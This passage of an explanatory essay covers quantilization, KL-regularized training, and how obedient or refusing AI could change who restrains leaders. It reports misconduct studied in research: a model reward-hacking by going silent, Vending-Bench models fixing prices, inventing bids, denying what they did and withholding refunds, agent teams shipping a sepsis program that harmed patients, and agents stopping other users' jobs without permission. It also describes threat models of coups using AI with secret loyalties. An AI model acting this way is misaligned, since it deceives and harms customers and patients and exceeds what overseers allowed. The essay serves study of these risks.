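2. Rank them by how well they are expected to serve the AI's goal.
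3. Keep the best fraction, q, and choose at random from it, using the same weights.

With q = 0.01, the AI picks from the top 1% of human-like actions. It should do better than a typical person, and it will rarely do anything that people almost never do. Taylor proved that its expected harm is at most 1/q times the human level, which is the expected harm from choosing among all the actions with their original weights.

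The proof is that discarding every action outside the top fraction q makes each remaining action 1/q times as likely as before. Suppose people choose among 10,000 equally likely actions, one of which is disastrous. With q = 0.01, the AI keeps the top 100. In the worst case, the disastrous action is among them, and the AI picks it 1 time in 100, compared with 1 in 10,000 for people.

| Fraction kept (q) | Highest possible chance of disaster |
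|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.0001 | Certain |

The table shows that as q shrinks, the AI becomes more like a maximizer and the guarantee weakens until it is useless. But *When to use quantilization* explains that for any given limit on how much more likely an action may become, no other method serves the goal better.

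A quantilizer's bound on harm holds whether people avoid an action out of kindness, fear or habit. However, the human level of harm has to be measured as if people's actions were taken from the AI's position. A small investor can sell all his shares without hurting anybody, but a fund that owns a tenth of the market might cause a crash by doing the same. If the AI controls far more than the people it copies, the human figure of 1 in 10,000 may be much too low.

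Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If an AI makes 100 independent decisions, each with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%, compared with about 1% for the person it copies. Delegation is also a problem, because a quantilizer should avoid building a ruthless helper if people would find that bizarre, but handing work to AI agents is now normal in offices.

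### When the imitator is only a guess

Taylor's bound assumes the AI has the correct probability of people taking each action, but in practice a developer has only a model trained to predict people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this difference matters for a common way of training language models.

The developer starts with a model that imitates human text, then trains it to earn rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the imitator would take an action 1 time in 1,000 and the new model always takes it, the new model's divergence from the imitator is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9. If a real person would never take that action, its divergence from the person is infinite. A model can therefore stay close to the imitator while behaving in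 a way no person would.

Cohen and colleagues' argument has four steps:

1. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't be sure what people would do, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take.
2. A system trained to earn rewards can find those actions and make them much more likely.
3. Strategies that earn nearly the highest possible reward tend to have short descriptions, such as "seize control of the reward."
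4. A careful imitator is especially reluctant to rule out simple behavior, so switching to such a strategy costs little.

More training data helps only very slowly, because new situations keep turning up, as developers of self-driving cars have found. A quantilizer that uses a learned imitator has the same weakness. If the imitator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking a disastrous action that people would never take, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could take it 1 time in 10.

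To test part of this argument, Cohen and colleagues trained the language model Mixtral to play a teacher and rewarded it when a student's replies sounded positive. They limited its total KL divergence to 20 for the whole conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing. The student, also played by Mixtral, then tended to say nothing back. The scoring program counted an empty reply as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Switching to silence used much of the permitted KL divergence, but staying silent added very little. Another language model, GPT-3.5, rated the original teacher better about 89% of the time.

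The experiment shows that a system can meet a statistical limit and still stop behaving as people ordinarily do. That is a reason not to rely on habit as a safeguard, at least when further training rewards something else. However, a silent teacher is not a catastrophe, and the experiment didn't test whether the most rewarding strategies are usually simple.

Cohen and colleagues proposed an imitator that keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. When the models differ, these probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the chance that the imitator asks for help. With high probability, the imitator never overestimates how likely the person is to do something. Nobody knew how to build a practical version, and asking for help works only if someone is available to answer.

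### Models asked to balance several goals

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models that understand a need for balance maintain that balance. They ran two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, through simple 100-step simulations, ten times per model in each simulation. In one simulation the model had to keep two quantities near a target of 100, much as a body regulates its temperature and blood sugar. In another, it divided ten units of effort at each step between two goals with diminishing returns.

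The models mostly managed a single target. With two, they often did well at first and then focused on only one. In one run, GPT-4o mini added larger and larger amounts to a quantity despite feedback showing growing penalties, and the quantity rose to more than 10,900 above its target. In a run of the effort simulation, Claude 3.5 Haiku first split its ten units of effort 3 to 7 between two goals. By step 11 it was giving all ten to one goal, and it continued to the end.

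These failures reduced the models' rewards, so they weren't a way of scoring higher. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have copied their own recent actions instead of following the instructions. If so, a model that at first imitates balanced people can later drift into imitating itself. An explicit reminder to balance the goals helped but didn't stop the failures.

The study doesn't report how often the models failed, and some runs went well throughout. Both models are old and weak by current standards. The study is better evidence that this kind of drift can happen than that it is common.

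### Models told to maximize profit

Giving a model a single goal is a harder test of the restraint it learned from people. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) warns that a model may make ecologically destructive choices if someone gives it a quota, threatens to shut it down or makes one metric its only objective. Simulated businesses offer some evidence of how models behave under this kind of pressure. In Vending-Bench, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and tries to make as much money as possible. Researchers at Harvard Business School also had AI agents run a simulated vending business for profit and found a "broad pattern" of misconduct, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026).

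Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ended with about $8,000 on average. Futurism reports that when Opus 4.6 competed with other models, it organized a price cartel, sent rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. Its successor, Opus 4.7, received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items and paid none. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refunded every customer and still made more money than Opus 4.7 in the competitive version, though it took part in price cartels.

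Misconduct didn't steadily rise or fall in later Claude models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often, and had dropped the other misconduct. It also earned less, though honesty may not be the reason, since at its highest setting the model had to compress its memory more than twice as often as Opus 4.7. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deceptive negotiation returned with Claude Fable 5, which also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

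TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 set a Vending-Bench record in August 2026 while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refund requests. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in a contest with two other models. One of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

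A model that takes the simulated business for a game may be imitating how people behave in games, since people who would never cheat a customer will bankrupt their friends in a board game. Even so, the results show that a simple instruction to make money can override the restraint a model learned from people. The contrast between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 suggests that the outcome depends on how a developer trains a model as well as on how capable it is.

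### How far good behavior carries over

Developers also try to teach good character directly. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehavior fell to about zero in a separate test that put the models themselves in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well. Training on cases like those in the test improved the models' scores on it but didn't improve their behavior in separate audits.

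This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to teach values instead of habits. Practicing on the test cases seems to have taught the models how to behave in those cases, while advising other people taught them something they could use elsewhere. The drug company might do the equivalent by training its AI to explain how a high price affects patients, instead of showing it thousands of $1,000 price tags.

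But fictional dilemmas are still very different from a situation in which nobody can stop the system. Jack Lindsey, writing in December 2026 about the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

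## AI that obeys the people in charge

An AI system could make an organization more single-minded just by doing what it was told. Human staff sometimes refuse orders, leak documents or resign, and leaders who expect this may hold back. If AI took over the same jobs and always obeyed, leaders would lose that reason for restraint, even though nobody's values had changed. The argument has five steps:

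1. Some leaders would push their goals much harder if their staff let them.
2. They hold back partly because they need help from people who might refuse it.
3. AI becomes able to do those people's work.
4. The AI does whatever the leader asks.
5. No other limit takes the place of the human staff.

The claim that some leaders would go further with fewer constraints is supported by rulers like Leopold II, who behaved far worse in the Congo than in Belgium. It doesn't hold for leaders like Truman, who was more reluctant to use the bomb than some of his officials. The best support for the claim that staff restrain leaders comes from cases like Moscow in 1991, when a coup failed because commanders were reluctant to shoot. The obedience of Reserve Police Battalion 101 is evidence against that claim. States that live on oil revenue offer the closest evidence of what happens when a government stops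 depending on its people. The two steps about AI are predictions, so historical cases can't settle them.

In the earlier example, the chief executive's own scruples counted for 1, his staff's for 14 and penalties for 5. The table compares him with a second chief executive, whose own scruples count for 14 and whose staff's count for only 1. The assumption is that restraint from the staff falls in proportion to the share of staff that AI replaces.

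| Staff replaced by obedient AI | Intensity (own scruples 1, staff 14) | Intensity (own scruples 14, staff 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Half | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| All | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| All, and penalties disappear | 5.0 | 0.36 |

Before the AI arrived, nobody could tell these two apart by watching them. The last row matters more for governments than for companies, because penalties depend on inspectors, judges and police officers, and a head of government might be able to put obedient AI in those jobs too.

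### Three versions of the argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can happen without anyone planning it. People steer companies and governments deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott. They also have influence because these institutions need them. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues think this need explains much of why states educate their citizens and give them political rights.

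They expect competition to gradually weaken this influence. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and a state that does the same may fear falling behind its rivals. Some remedies could also shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, citizens would depend more on the government even as it needed them less.

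This version is the broadest, but its historical premise is shaky. Leopold needed Congolese labor and Mao needed the peasants' grain, and both took what they needed by force. A ruler's need for people's work protects them only if they can withhold it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they also assume uninterrupted technological progress, an assumption that has held so far.

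*The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago, compares income from AI labor to income from oil. Drago later developed the idea in an essay series with Rudolf Laine. Suppose a government spends 10 on a student's education and later collects 15 more in taxes as a result. A government that cares only about revenue will pay for the schooling. Once AI can do the graduate's job more cheaply, the extra 15 disappears and such a government loses its reason to run schools, though one that values education for its own sake will keep paying.

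The evidence from oil states supports this argument better for autocracies than for democracies. The comparison may understate the danger, though, because an oil state can do without taxpayers' money but still needs human soldiers and police officers, whereas a state with capable AI might not need them either. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that the scenario seems to assume AI will stop improving once it can do every job but before it becomes dangerous itself.

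Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, are concerned with deliberate seizures of power. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and describe three ways it could help a small group:

1. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI that is loyal only to them.
2. Someone who builds AI systems could give them a secret loyalty before the army or government starts using them.
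3. A few senior people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to gain power.

The summary of *AI-enabled coups* names heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and warns that even established democracies are at risk. Only the first route to a coup depends on a leader no longer needing his staff. An AI with a secret loyalty would not obey the people officially in charge.

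### How much human staff are worth

One objection is that human subordinates usually comply anyway, as most of Battalion 101 did. Obedient machines would have made little difference there. They would matter more where any one of several people can block an order, as in the earlier example of five officers who each had a 20% chance of refusing. If obedient AI replaced three of them, the order would get through 64% of the time, up from about a third, and if it replaced all five, the order would always get through. The objection is therefore stronger for a massacre by replaceable men in an occupied country than for a coup that needs several commanders.

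AI can also serve citizens, courts and journalists. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse* proposes making AI available to everyone, so that a few people can't monopolize its benefits. Such tools might have helped the residents of Campos who underestimated their town's oil income. But information helps only people who have some way to act on it. The Congolese knew far more about Leopold's rule than Belgian voters did but could do little about it, while the voters could pressure the parliament that eventually took the Congo from him.

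Good institutions can survive an oil windfall, as Norway's did, which is encouraging for countries that already have free elections and honest courts. But Norway's politicians still needed votes, and its courts and ministries still employed people who could object to an illegal order. If AI replaced those people, institutions might keep their rules but lose the staff who enforced them.

The plotter may also misjudge his AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it to hand the power over, and can't easily use humans to control it. A cautious leader might therefore keep some human staff for his own protection, which would leave him partly dependent on human cooperation, as leaders were before AI.

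### Remedies and what they assume

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents should serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. They worry most about governments, where legal immunities often protect officials from lawsuits. A government staffed by what they call "AI henchmen" could more easily carry out unlawful orders than one staffed by people. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want proof that an AI agent will obey the law, even when told not to, before it gets any government power.

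Current law places duties only on legal persons, so it places none on AI. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) compares telling AI to follow the law today to telling cows to follow it. He and his colleagues propose that the law impose duties on AI directly, without making it a legal person. A harder problem is that some leaders write the law. In the Congo Free State, Leopold's companies collected rubber as a tax, so an AI that followed the state's laws might have helped them.

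Anthropic relies more on the AI's own judgment. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review article, quotes from the company's 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave and why. The constitution compares Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters, and says it should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Such refusals could prevent abuses even where the law permits them. But training would have to give Claude values that it still acts on in situations unlike any it has met, and earlier results on that were mixed.

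It also requires Anthropic to leave those values alone. A developer can retrain a model more easily than an army can change a soldier's conscience. An article in Lawfare objects that a real constitution limits the ruler's power in order to protect the ruled, which isn't the purpose of Anthropic's document. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes the document as a training tool that doesn't legally bind the company. Madison similarly worried about relying on written limits, which he called "parchment barriers." Ball (2026) quotes that phrase in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, which opens a blog by an OpenAI team on how to preserve individual rights.

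Other proposals rely on people and organizations outside the AI. Kulveit and colleagues want to strengthen human influence over important decisions, though they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop its loss. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, giving several parties access to the most capable ones, and having governments buy AI for critical jobs from several independent suppliers. Their approach is close to Madison's plan of setting ambition against ambition.

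| Remedy | What would restrain the leader | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| AI that refuses illegal orders | The law | The leader changes the law |
| AI that refuses illegitimate ones | The AI's values | Training fails, or the developer changes them |
| People in important decisions | Their values and fears | They comply, or rivals without them win |
| Several suppliers, with audits | Rivalry between organizations | One leader gains control of them all |

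These remedies have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to use several of them together. For example, people in important posts could still object to an abusive law that an AI had to follow.

### The worry about AI that refuses

An AI that can refuse a leader has some power over him. If a single model ran a country's army and tax office, its refusal could stop the government whether or not the model was right.

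People in the AI industry were already arguing about a broader form of this worry, that AI might end up in charge. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that the industry had largely accepted that AI would increasingly control governments and companies. He said people accepted this because they thought it was inevitable, even if they didn't think it was good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball based his essay *The Silent Consensus* (2026) on the lecture. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes one such person, an employee of a large AI company who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule. The employee didn't prefer this outcome but feared human extinction more.

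The dispute became public on November 25. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. It listed past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including one that society would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI. He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they decide worse. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made similar comments that month.

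Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

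The reply didn't convince everyone. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's own writing that he supports a handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, complains that opponents of a handover have no better plan. Except for not building superintelligence, every alternative he knows of seems to him unstable or at least as bad.

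An AI that can refuse orders has less power than one that governs. Anthropic told Axios that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, which is compatible with refusing some orders as long as people can do the job themselves or switch to another system. If nobody else could run the army or the tax office, people would have no way to get the job done after a refusal. Keeping capable people and rival AI systems available would therefore help against both an AI that obeys too readily and one that nobody can overrule.

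### Whether AI staff would check one another

Human staff also differ, so a leader can seldom count on all of them. Copies of one AI model, however, may all react the same way. If the five officers in the earlier example were copies that always made the same choice, with a 20% chance that they all refused, the order would get through 80% of the time instead of about a third of the time.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents do react alike. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a warning sent to everyone led the agents to keep avoiding a road with spare room. People's habits varied more, which may be why they used the roads more evenly. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that also left capacity unused. Giving each agent a different random number reduced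 the loss. Buying AI from several suppliers might also add some variety, though models from different companies can share weaknesses.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of AI agents behave as safely as one agent working alone. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the teams built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the other 73 were discharged at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

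Teams of agents sacrificed more patients to save money than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams' sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. But in a second task, where a news recommender had to balance page views against limiting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So more capable models don't reliably make teams safer or more dangerous.

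The main problem in the sepsis task was that no agent treated the whole program as its responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test it, notice that it would harm patients, or fix it when they noticed. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less in the news task. The men of Battalion 101 also found it easier to take part when each did only a piece of the work.

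Asking agents to review one another's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable fix was to write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any agent's work. Srinivasan and colleagues also had teams write consulting proposals, some for clients who wanted to evade sanctions or sell predatory loans. These tests come closest to showing whether AI staff would restrain a bad leader. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, though the gap was smaller for most other models. Adding an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command made the Opus 4.1 teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's.

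Those agents all worked toward a shared goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each agent a different user to serve, which is closer to a world where every citizen has an AI assistant. In its 77 scenarios, users competed for something scarce, such as a computing budget or clinic appointments. The table shows how Claude Opus 5 did in three of the four settings, as a percentage of the best possible result.

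| Setting | One agent for all users | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic appointments | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, group orders and bookings, a single agent honored one user's special request about twice as often as separate agents did. When the number of agents sharing the computing budget rose from 4 to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did.

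These conflicts hold the group back, much as quarrels between engineers and sales staff can hold back a company. But the work they held back was useful, and there was no sign that they would hinder harmful goals more than good ones. A leader could also avoid the conflicts by using a single agent that answers only to him. This weakens the hope that giving everyone an AI assistant will balance a powerful government, since separate assistants may be much worse at working together than the government's AI.

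Better instructions fixed some of the failures. Clear rules raised the success rate of the clinic teams using Opus 5 to 95%, above the single agent's 84%, and adding a team lead helped with the computing budget. So AI staff can probably provide some of the checks that human staff do, if somebody designs the team that way. A leader who wants no checks can leave out the ethics lead, whereas human employees may object without being asked.
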